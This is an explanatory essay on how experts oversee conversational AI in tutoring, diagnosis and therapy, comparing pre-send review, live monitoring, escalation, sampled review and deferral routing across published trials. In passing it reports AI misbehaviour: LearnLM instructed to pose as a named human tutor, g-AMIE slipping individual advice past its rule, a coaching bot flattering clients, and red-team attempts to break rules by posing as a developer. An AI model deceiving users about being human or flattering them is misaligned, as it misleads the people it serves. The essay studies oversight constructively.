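# Expert review in conversational AI products and the legal duty of human oversight

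## What does it mean to keep an expert in the loop?

An *expert in the loop* is a person with relevant competence who can check, change or stop an AI product's output or decision. Conversational AI products exchange messages with people in ordinary language, for example to take medical histories, tutor students, answer customers or coach therapy clients between sessions. Some of the organisations that run them give this role to a doctor, therapist, tutor, lawyer or trained support agent.

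*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the older phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human in a cockpit prevents unintended harm, the human in a weapons system authorises consequential actions, and the human in machine learning supplies judgments for further training. A clinician who corrects a chatbot's draft may do all three with one edit, which is partly why people use the phrase so loosely.

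To keep an expert in the loop, an organisation has to set up the role on purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a cross-disciplinary seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which a person is assigned to monitor the system and intervene when a risk calls for it. A user who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer in this sense.

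### Competence, authority and accountability

The word "expert" covers three properties, and a person can have one without the others. Competence means knowing the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer. Authority means having the power to change the outcome. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome afterwards to an employer, a licensing board or a court.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they read anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors had the competence to review the chats, since they knew the subject well enough to teach it, but they had little influence over the assistant. Each week they wrote feedback on at least five conversations. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of that feedback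 before letting it affect what students saw, and used it to update the model only once. The tutors doubted throughout that their work mattered, even after the researchers redesigned their screens.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, mention a manager who can in theory override a hiring tool's recommendation. If this manager has never done the job being filled, does not know what the tool measures, and never has to justify a result to anyone, she has the authority to reverse any recommendation but not the competence to tell which ones should be reversed.

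The standard accountability case is the self-driving Uber that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced a possible manslaughter charge when *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the case. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The case is an imperfect example because the driver was able to steer the car. A closer parallel in a chat product would be a clinician whose name goes under every message, even though the messages go out too fast for the clinician to read.

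Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, organisations that use the most strictly regulated systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This requirement does not mention personal accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that overseers know they may override the system, have the relevant information when they decide, and face no career penalty for overriding it when their employer measures how many cases they complete.

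Experts in the loop need accurate information as well as training and the ability to intervene. Elish recounts that at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators were trained and could control the pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. They inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed.

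### Where the expert can stand

An example with invented details and figures helps to compare the possible arrangements. A clinic runs a chat service in which an AI drafts replies to about 30 patient messages an hour. A clinician who earns 120 dollars an hour needs 90 seconds to review each draft, so reviewing all of them takes 45 minutes of every hour. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The AI drafts a reply saying yes, which is wrong because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. What happens next depends on the clinician's place in the process.

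The expert may have done her work before launch, by writing rules and tests. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching tool that Grow Therapy, an American company, offers to clients between therapy sessions. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company. Licensed psychologists wrote the tool's instructions, which bar it from recommending medication or intervening in a crisis. They also wrote test conversations, including one in which a simulated client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more than his prescribed dose. An expert who works this way relies on imagined or past conversations and can rule out a whole class of answers at once. At the clinic, a rule against answering questions about drug combinations would stop the ibuprofen reply, but only if someone thought of the rule and the model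 follows it.

In *pre-send review*, an expert approves, edits or replaces the AI's message before the user sees it. If the AI wrongly answers yes to a patient's question, a clinician who reads the question and the draft can change the answer to no, and the patient never learns there was an error. Only this kind of review lets an expert stop a particular bad message the AI has already written from reaching the user, provided the expert notices the mistake.

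In *asynchronous review*, the expert does the pre-send review after the AI has finished talking with the user, at a time that suits the expert. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, and actors playing patients. AMIE took the history while a second AI agent checked each reply and removed any individual medical advice. The physician later opened a screen showing the transcript, a structured case note and a draft message to the patient. She could edit the note and the draft, then either authorise the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Because the physician controls all of the advice but doesn't conduct the interview, she has to spot anything AMIE failed to ask about, such as blood thinners, and go back to the patient.

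*Live monitoring* means that an expert watches the conversation and can interrupt it, but does not approve each message. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician followed each of 100 chats between AMIE and real patients over a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician was to interrupt if the patient asked to stop or if there were signs of immediate danger to the patient or others, serious distress over the AI, or potential clinical harm. After the chat, the physician stayed on the call and corrected the AI's mistakes. A clinician monitoring this way reads the ibuprofen advice at the same time as the patient, so she cannot stop it from being sent, but she can probably correct it before the patient acts on it.

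In *escalation*, the conversation passes from the AI to a person when the user asks for one or when a rule or model flags it. The expert sees only the conversations that are escalated. At Grow Therapy, a second model checks every client message for signs of risk. When it finds a serious one, the software pauses the chat, displays crisis lines and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to turn the tool back on. This is looser than a live handover because nobody takes over the conversation immediately. A clinician may never see a question about a sore knee, because it might well not be flagged and the patient has no reason to ask for a human if the AI's answer sounds confident.

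The last position is *sampled review*, in which experts read a chosen share of conversations after they have ended. This is too late to help the patient on warfarin, and it helps later patients only if somebody acts on the findings. Reviewers at Grow Therapy noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the threshold. The statistics tutors did the same kind of review, but their findings mostly didn't lead to changes.

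An organisation can combine these positions, and Grow Therapy relies on rules and tests, escalation and sampling together.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Writers on oversight often distinguish a human *in* the loop from a human *on* the loop. In the clearest account, by Baum and Laux, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, modify or override its output.

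An expert is in the loop when nothing goes out without her approval, and on the loop when messages go out unless she intervenes. If the clinic's drafts wait for the clinician to click, none go out while she is on a break. If each draft instead goes out after two minutes unless she objects, they all go out during her break, even though the screen and the staff are the same. Pre-send review therefore puts the expert in the loop, while live monitoring puts her on the loop. Sampled review is a weaker form of on-the-loop oversight because it can change only later conversations.

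Other authors define these roles differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the human in the loop of an AI therapy is a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors its effect and manages any harm, but need not approve any messages. Authors also disagree on the meaning of "asynchronous". Vedadi and colleagues apply it to review after the chat but before the patient gets the advice, while Baum and Laux apply it to review after the output has taken effect. A vendor who says "a clinician is in the loop" therefore tells us very little without explaining what the clinician sees and when.

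Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every output but does so without judgment provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop, who can intervene but need not approve each output, may protect people better. They also treat human oversight as always an on-the-loop role, though they accept that one person can be both in and on the loop. This follows more from their definitions than from any evidence. Even without those definitions, a clinician who clicks through 30 drafts an hour has become part of the production process, and somebody else should check from time to time whether she is using judgment when she approves them.

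### Two reasons for having the expert

One reason to pay for an expert is to improve the answers. The natural measure of whether this works is the *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lower that rate. This reason for review could also disappear if the AI improves enough. Hank Greely, a law professor who contributed to the American Academy's volume, would require a human until solid evidence shows that the AI does as well alone, and then drop the requirement. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman, in the same volume, holds that a human must always be there.

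The other reason is a legal duty, which applies regardless of the catch rate. The two reasons do not always apply together. The statistics students learned that tutors would read their chats for quality assurance. Faas and colleagues think that the AI Act may require oversight where AI helps to grade or assess students, but their assistant only discussed exercises.

Legal duties to involve a human come in three kinds:

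- A law can require oversight of a system, as the AI Act will for *high-risk systems*, meaning those in the categories to which it attaches its strictest duties; the annotated text of *Article 14* gives start dates of December 2027 and August 2028.
- A law can give a person the right to a human, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation does, on a common reading, by restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing".
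- A law can reserve certain work to licensed professionals, as many jurisdictions do with diagnosis and treatment.

Each kind has its own terms. The AI Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, reproduces the full definitions. If the clinic bought its chat service from a software company, the company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. A *solely automated decision* is a decision about a person made without *meaningful human involvement*. To be meaningfully involved, someone must understand the case, consider it and have the power to change the result.

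The ibuprofen reply bears most directly on licensing. It tells a particular patient which drug she may take, and Vedadi and colleagues reserved that sort of individual advice for a physician. A clinic could need a clinician for such advice even if its software fell outside the high-risk categories.

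## What happens when an expert follows every conversation?

The most thorough way to supervise a conversational AI product is to have an expert read every conversation. Researchers have tried this with tutors who approve each message, physicians who review a finished interview, and physicians or trained staff who read along and step in when something goes wrong. The published trials are small, and people who built the AI took part in all of them, so we should treat the favourable results with some caution.

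### Approving each message: the LearnLM and Eedi trial

Eedi runs an online maths platform that many UK secondary schools use in lessons. In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools, which they describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Pupils received help if they got the first question of a short unit wrong. For 91 pupils, this was a pre-written hint. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned the tutor in each session either to write the messages herself or to supervise LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching.

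In supervised sessions, a pupil's wrong answer triggered an alert to a team of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and one of them opened a chat. Eedi's software sent LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the misconception that usually leads to that answer, with instructions to ask one short question at a time and never give away the solution. LearnLM drafted a message, but the platform sent nothing to the pupil until the tutor had approved, edited or replaced the draft. Each time the pupil replied, LearnLM drafted another message and the tutor reviewed it. The tutors were to revise each draft until they would be satisfied to send it as their own.

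The instructions also told LearnLM to pose as a named tutor, and the suggested replies to a rude pupil included a reminder that "you are speaking to a real person". The consent process had explained to pupils that tutors might rely on AI, and a real person approved each message. The reminder was therefore roughly true, but it would be false if Eedi removed the tutor and kept the instructions.

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts over seven weeks, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. Many of the 926 changes were small. The median edit altered 59 characters, and some tutors only deleted an emoji.

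Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM often asked pupils who had found the right answer to explain why it was right, when the tutors could see that a bored 14-year-old wanted to move on. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it received no record of earlier sessions. Nearly two thirds of the edits therefore dealt with how a pupil would take a message rather than whether the maths was right.

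The tutors found no harmful drafts and only five with factual errors. In one, LearnLM wrote that the pupil had chosen "certain" when he had chosen "impossible". In another, it inserted a word in Chinese characters into an English sentence.

Google and Eedi give the error rate as 0.1%, or five in 3,617. However, the tutors looked for errors only in the drafts they had changed during the trial. Any wrong draft that a tutor approved would be among the 2,691 unedited messages and would not count. The tutors therefore caught five errors, but we don't know how many LearnLM made. To work out what share the tutors caught, somebody would have to recheck the approved drafts as well.

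The pupils who chatted with a tutor did better than those who got hints, whether or not LearnLM wrote the drafts:

| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

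The last row is the most interesting because it measures whether pupils could apply what they had learned to a new topic. Supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than the tutors alone, which I find encouraging but not conclusive. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so a small disadvantage is also possible, though the LearnLM team puts the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. The comparison rests on 704 observations from at most 74 pupils, many of whom appear repeatedly.

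The trial didn't test LearnLM without a tutor, so it can't isolate what the supervision added. The tutors may have kept frustrated pupils from giving up, or they may have added very little, since they left three quarters of the drafts unchanged. They may even have held pupils back, because their most common edit cut short LearnLM's deeper questions, and the possible gain was in the kind of understanding those questions are meant to build. Adding a group of pupils who received LearnLM's drafts directly, with a tutor watching for safety, would help to separate these possibilities.

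The comparison with tutors working alone is also complicated, because the same tutors did both jobs. Three of the five who gave interviews said they had picked up teaching ideas from the drafts. If they used those ideas in their own sessions, the measured difference would be too small.

The results probably apply best to subjects where questions have known correct answers. Every wrong option on Eedi's platform corresponds to a known misconception, and both LearnLM and the tutor had access to the correct solution. The LearnLM team warns that the trial offers limited evidence for subjects like history or literature. A clinician reviewing a draft about ibuprofen also has no answer key, and has to know or look up whether the patient takes warfarin.

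### Reviewing the finished interview: g-AMIE

An expert who must approve every message has to stay at the screen for as long as the user is typing. Vedadi and colleagues avoid this by separating the interview from the advice. Their version of AMIE, called g-AMIE (the "g" is for guardrails), takes the patient's history but must not give individualised medical advice. They define such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes, for a particular patient. A physician supplies the advice later.

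The interview has three phases:

1. g-AMIE asks about the complaint, the patient's history and any medication until it has enough for an initial list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
2. It asks narrower questions to tell the candidates on the list apart.
3. It summarises what it has gathered, asks the patient to correct the summary, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

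The second AI agent screens each message for such advice, using a written definition and a set of examples. If this guardrail agent finds any, it rewrites the message, with a limit of three rewrites per turn so that the patient doesn't wait too long. Vedadi and colleagues added it because patients naturally press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give them. When one actor asked whether her symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not provide a diagnosis. Like the Eedi tutors, the guardrail agent checks every message before the user sees it, but it looks for only one kind of fault.

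After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a format physicians already use. The letters stand for subjective (the patient's account), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (what to do next). The system writes the sections in that order because the assessment and plan depend on the facts in the first two. It then drafts a message to the patient.

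The physician reviews all this in the "clinician cockpit", an interface that Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten outpatient physicians. If she does not approve the draft message, she sends a standard one asking the patient to come in for a follow-up consultation.

The physician's access to the transcript matters. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so g-AMIE rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note could not have spotted the omission.

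K Health, a virtual clinic, already does something similar outside the laboratory. A chatbot conducts the first interview, and Vedadi and colleagues report that licensed clinicians then review the transcript and deal with the patient themselves.

#### How the review went

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 simulated scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to follow the no-advice rule. More experienced physicians then reviewed and edited the notes without knowing who had done the interview. They were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after the edits, so we can compare the AI's own work with the reviewed version, which we can't do with the Eedi trial.

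g-AMIE kept to the no-advice rule in 90% of the scenarios. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants managed 91.7% and the physicians 71.7%, perhaps because physicians are used to giving advice when they see fit. None of g-AMIE's lapses was clear-cut. In a borderline case, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. Only one evaluator rated each conversation, though, and people disagree about what counts as advice: when three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier dialogues, their agreement was 80%.

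Even so, an evaluator judged that six of the 60 conversations contained advice. The physician could not have stopped it, since she read the transcript only after the patient had left. In this design, software controls everything before the final message, which a physician controls.

The physicians accepted g-AMIE's patient message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. But the independent evaluators approved of the physicians' decisions in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Their main complaint was that the physicians had not edited the notes appropriately.

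The edits also failed to improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of the 60 scenarios (the two percentages happen to match). The physicians improved the diagnosis in four scenarios, made it worse in 13 (21.7%) and left it about as good as before in 43. They did somewhat better with the notes that people had written, where the edits failed to help in 80% to 83.3% of cases. Part of the reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, since changing a correct diagnosis can only make it worse.

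Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers and the evaluators had different ideas of what makes a good note. g-AMIE's notes were long, and the reviewers often shortened them, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis. Some also edited with billing or other clinicians in mind. An evaluator could rate an edited note lower even though the patient's care would be the same. The reviewers also made useful changes that a rating of the diagnosis would miss, such as correcting invented details and adding advice on when to seek urgent care.

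I find this explanation plausible for some of the 13 cases, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of them. An average over 60 cases is also a poor test of a safeguard against rare disasters. A physician who makes a dozen notes slightly worse but stops one dangerous prescription may well be worth having, yet she would score poorly on this measure. The study is too small to show how often that happens.

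Some of the reviewers' difficulties came from the design. In interviews, they said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient directly, but the cockpit offered only the message or a follow-up. Reviewing also took effort, though it took less of a physician's time than a full text consultation.

### Watching live: AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

The live monitoring study by Brodeur and colleagues involved real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients possible diagnoses directly, to discuss with their doctor. Having a physician watch made sense because a bad suggestion would reach the patient immediately.

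Seven physicians shared the job of supervisor. Their four grounds for stopping a chat were danger, distress, potential clinical harm and the patient's request. Of these, potential clinical harm leaves the most room for judgment. A supervisor might reasonably let a doubtful diagnosis pass because she would talk to the patient right after the chat and another doctor would see the patient within days.

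The supervisors stopped none of the 100 completed chats, but spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one.

AMIE was sometimes wrong, even though no supervisor stopped a chat. Its first-choice diagnosis matched the eventual one for 55 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its whole list missed the eventual diagnosis for ten. This is a reasonable record for a chatbot that couldn't examine the patients or see their medical files. But a count of stops measures only how often a supervisor saw a reason to end the chat, which happens much less often than an error.

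The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Every patient needed a computer and had English as their main language. Patients knew that a physician was watching, so they may have been less inclined to argue with AMIE or test its limits.

The filters missed two of the 114 patients who started a chat, who wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given for the appointment. One conversation concerned pregnancy and the other mental health. The researchers left both out of the 100. A company that plans lighter supervision for "low-risk" conversations should expect some users to change the subject.

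### What zero events in 100 can tell us

Stops may sometimes be necessary even if none occurred in 100 chats. If every chat independently has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in 100 chats is (1 − *p*)^100. That is 37% if *p* is 1%, 13% if *p* is 2%, and just under 5% if *p* is 3%.

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to exactly 5%:

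(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, a service with 10,000 similar chats a month could have around 300 that needed to be stopped. Dividing three by the number of chats gives a quick estimate of this upper bound, so a study would need about 3,000 chats without a stop to lower it to one in a thousand.

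Even 3% is a little too favorable to AMIE. After 50 encounters, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. If we treat the two versions as different products, each was tested in only about 50 chats, and the bound for each is nearly 6%. The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble those in the study and that supervisors noticed every chat that met the criteria. It doesn't cover emergencies, which the study excluded.

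*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot of a therapy chatbot for students in which therapists could monitor the exchanges, with alerts for potentially harmful content. There were no alerts, which could mean that the chatbot behaved well, that the pilot was too small to show a problem, or that the alert system missed something.

### Reading every message after it goes out: Therabot

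A physician can watch a single chat from beginning to end, but it is much harder to watch someone who may write to a chatbot at any hour for weeks. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau faced this problem in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, which tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 used Therabot and the rest were waitlist controls.

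Staff checked all of Therabot's responses, but accounts differ on when. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before the user saw it. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that trained staff reviewed messages after they were sent and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) also mentions corrections to participants. Review after sending is more likely, because staff who screened messages beforehand would not have needed to send corrections.

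Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from Therabot. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* cites medical advice as an example of what staff had to correct. Comparing these 28 interventions with the zero stops in Boston doesn't show that Therabot is the more dangerous product. Its users talked to it for weeks rather than in a single chat, and they had the mental health problems that the Boston study excluded.

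Like the Eedi trial, the Therabot trial did not test its chatbot alone. Participants' symptoms improved, but staff supervised the chatbot, which limits the trial's value as evidence for an unsupervised product. In the same review, most of the other chatbot studies reported no human monitoring during the intervention.

Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot that answers patients for the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner rates every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. At the end, the practitioner reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. If Mo wrongly told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe, the patient could easily take a tablet within those 15 minutes, but the correction would probably arrive before the second dose.

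### What each design can prevent, interrupt or repair

The designs differ mainly in what the user has already read by the time the expert can act:

| Design | What the expert can prevent | What the expert can only interrupt or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each message (LearnLM and Eedi) | Any bad message that she notices | Errors that she approved and discovers later |
| Asynchronous review (g-AMIE) | Bad advice in the final message | Advice that slips out during the interview; questions that the AI failed to ask |
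| Live monitoring (AMIE in Boston) | Further bad messages, once she stops the chat | The message that the patient has just read |
| Checking after sending (Therabot, Mo) | Continued reliance on a bad message | Anything the user read or did before the correction |

Whether an expert should approve every message before it is sent depends on how quickly a bad message can cause harm and whether anyone can undo it. A misleading hint in a maths lesson wastes a few minutes of a pupil's time, so it is hard to justify approving every hint on safety grounds alone. Review by Eedi's tutors may still be worthwhile if it improves the teaching. If someone who is considering suicide receives a harmful reply, a correction 15 minutes later may be too late.

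Missing questions need a different remedy from wrong statements. An Eedi tutor can replace a draft with the question LearnLM should have asked, and the live supervisor in Boston could ask a missed question in the conversation after the chat. A physician who reviews a g-AMIE interview has to call the patient back to ask. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs the scenario writers had listed, more than either group of clinicians did. Good clinicians don't ask about every possible warning sign, but a reviewer still has to decide whether any of the missing ones mattered. A fluent, well-organised note may make her less likely to consider what is missing.

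These arrangements all also need enough experts to read everything. Scult and colleagues say that clinician review of every output does not work at the scale their company needs. The company's coaching tool has already handled 352,649 conversations.

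## How can experts oversee conversations they mostly do not read?

A company whose experts cannot read every conversation has to choose which ones they read. Companies usually do this by *routing*, in which a rule or a second model estimates the risk of each conversation and the software sends some conversations to a person. A rule might pick out every message that names a medicine. A model can also recognise risks that no keyword would reveal, such as a client hinting that he has stopped eating, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a rule's.

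Routing can happen before a message is sent (pre-send review of a fraction of the drafts), during the chat (escalation), or afterwards (sampled review). The expert can only correct what reaches her, so the estimate of risk matters as much as her skill.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing when

probability of a harmful error × catch rate × cost of the harm > cost of review and delay

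At the invented clinic, a 90-second review costs 3 dollars. Suppose the clinician catches 60% of harmful errors, and each one she misses causes 1,000 dollars of harm. Reviewing a harmful draft then prevents 600 dollars of harm on average, so review pays if the chance that a draft is harmful exceeds 3/600, or 0.5%. If she catches only 30%, the threshold rises to 1%, so a less attentive reviewer is worth using on fewer drafts.

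Routing helps because risk is usually uneven. Suppose that three of the 30 drafts in an hour concern medicines and each have a 1.5% chance of being harmful, while the other 27 each have a 0.05% chance. If the clinician catches 60% of the harmful drafts she reviews, reviewing the three costs 9 dollars and prevents 27 dollars of harm on average. Reviewing the other 27 costs 81 dollars and prevents about 8 dollars of harm. The clinician gets more than three quarters of the benefit by reading a tenth of the drafts.

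The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake, as these invented figures show:

| Product and error | Cost of a review | Catch rate | Cost of the harm | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, bad medical advice | $3 | 60% | $1,000 | 0.5% |
| Clinic, less attentive reviewer | $3 | 30% | $1,000 | 1% |
| Online shop, wrong refund policy | $1 | 60% | $40 | 4.2% |
| Therapy chatbot, life-threatening reply | $3 | 60% | $1,000,000 | 0.0005% |

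The shop can send nearly all of its chatbot's replies without review. The therapy company should review a reply even if the chance of disaster is only one in 200,000. In practice, this means reviewing every conversation that touches on suicide.

If the expert reads a message after the user does, the rule should count only the harm that she can still undo. Reviewers can also cause harm, as in the g-AMIE study, where physicians worsened more diagnoses than they improved. If one clinic review in 1,000 turned a good reply into a harmful one, that would add a dollar to the cost of each review and raise the threshold from 0.5% to about 0.67%. A dollar's worth of inconvenience from waiting would raise the threshold by the same amount.

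### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for an expert being better at some kinds of question than others. Machine learning researchers have studied systems that do, an approach called *learning to defer*. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), an early paper on the subject, uses a classifier to predict the answer and a rejector to decide, for each case, whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. Both are trained on past cases, each with the correct answer and the expert's decision.

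Write *h* for the classifier's answer, *m* for the expert's and *y* for the correct one. The system makes a mistake on a case if

(it keeps the case and *h* ≠ *y*) or (it defers and *m* ≠ *y*)

and the aim is to make as few of these mistakes as possible. The best policy is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. Suppose the classifier has a 70% chance of identifying a rash from a written description, and a clinician who reads the same description has a 65% chance. Deferring makes things worse, even though the classifier is unsure. If the classifier is 95% likely to be right about a drug combination and the clinician 99%, deferring helps, even though the classifier is fairly confident.

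An algorithm can't easily minimise a count of mistakes, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count the same and so doesn't show which direction would reduce it. The 2020 paper therefore replaces the count with a smoother quantity and proves that this substitute is "consistent", which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best policy for the original count.

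The classifier that works best with an expert may not be the one with the best average score. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of training the classifier to cover the expert's weaknesses. If the clinic's doctors are excellent on heart problems and poor on skin problems, a small model should concentrate on skin problems. The paper also presents methods for choosing which cases to ask the expert about, because expert decisions are expensive to collect.

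The simple version treats all mistakes as equally bad and sets no limit on the expert's time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses both problems, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes over time. All this work applies only loosely to conversation, because a classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, whereas a chatbot can phrase a reply in countless ways, and some faults develop over many messages.

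#### When the model is confidently wrong

Many routing systems use the model's own confidence to decide which cases experts review. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022), for example, the software passes a case to human experts when the classifier has low confidence. This works if the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, but a confident error reaches the user without expert review.

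The question about ibuprofen and a sore knee could easily produce such an error. Most people who ask it can safely take the drug, so a model given only the message might put the risk at 0.1%. By the clinic's rule, a review would prevent 60 cents' worth of harm and cost 3 dollars, so the software sends the reply without one. But this patient's medical record lists warfarin, so the reply is certainly wrong, and a review would have been worth 600 dollars. The 2022 paper allows for human experts who have information the classifier lacks. A clinician with the record open has such information, but this doesn't help if the software never sends her the reply to review.

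Checking that the risk estimates are right on average won't expose the problem either. Suppose the model gives 10,000 drafts a risk of 0.2% and 20 turn out to be harmful, as predicted. If all 20 went to the 200 patients on blood thinners, the risk for those patients was 10%, and a clinician should have reviewed every draft sent to them. The clinic could give the routing model access to medication lists, or send every question about drugs to a clinician. Neither would help with a danger nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to read some conversations that look safe.

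### Grow Therapy's three layers

Scult and colleagues describe how Grow Therapy combined these methods in its coaching tool over about ten months. The company has three layers of oversight: limits and tests before launch, a safety model that runs during the chat, and scoring and review afterwards.

Before launch, psychologists defined the tool as a coach that helps clients practise skills and reflect. The company runs each new version of the instructions through simulated conversations with many turns, because a reply can be reasonable by itself and wrong in context. If the version passes, some real clients get it while others keep the old one, and the company compares the results. Staff and an outside security firm also try to get the tool to break its rules, for example by posing as a developer who needs to debug it. Other tests check that the safety system doesn't treat harmless conversations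 as emergencies.

During the chat, the safety model runs alongside the coaching model and checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence and medical emergencies. If the concern is mild, the tool checks on the client and suggests help. For example, it might ask a client who describes fights with a partner whether she feels safe at home. The tool pauses and alerts the therapist only if the concern is serious. Therapists can read their clients' coaching conversations in a control panel, and can switch the tool off for one client or all of them.

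The safety model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, so a bad reply to an ordinary message cannot be caught until the third layer. There, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection of the conversations. They give priority to safety events, read low-scoring and unusually long conversations at a higher rate, and add a random sample of the rest.

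The reviewers found the false alarms over panic in this way. After the company changed the threshold, it found fewer unnecessary interruptions and no loss in detecting real danger. The reviewers also found that the coach flattered clients. When clients complained about other people, it tended to agree instead of helping them consider their own part in the conflict.

Scult and colleagues illustrate this fault with a made-up chat about a client's friend, who blames her bad behaviour on bipolar disorder. The coach calls the relationship unhealthy and encourages the client to end it, but never asks about the friend's side. Each reply sounds kind, and none contains anything that should trigger a safety model designed to detect emergencies.

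The company traced the flattery partly to the coach's memory. As a conversation went on, the model had more of the client's view of events to draw on, and its replies began to agree with that view. The company gave the model less of the earlier conversation, and the model's scores for flattery improved. A shorter memory could cause other problems, such as the model losing track of a medicine that the client mentioned earlier.

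These discoveries are useful, and the company acted on them, but without a control group they don't show whether clients were safer than they would have been under a different arrangement. Scult and colleagues report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, but an automated judge produced that figure, and people often feel better after writing down their troubles. The researchers don't say how many conversations the clinicians read or how many crises the safety model missed. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research.

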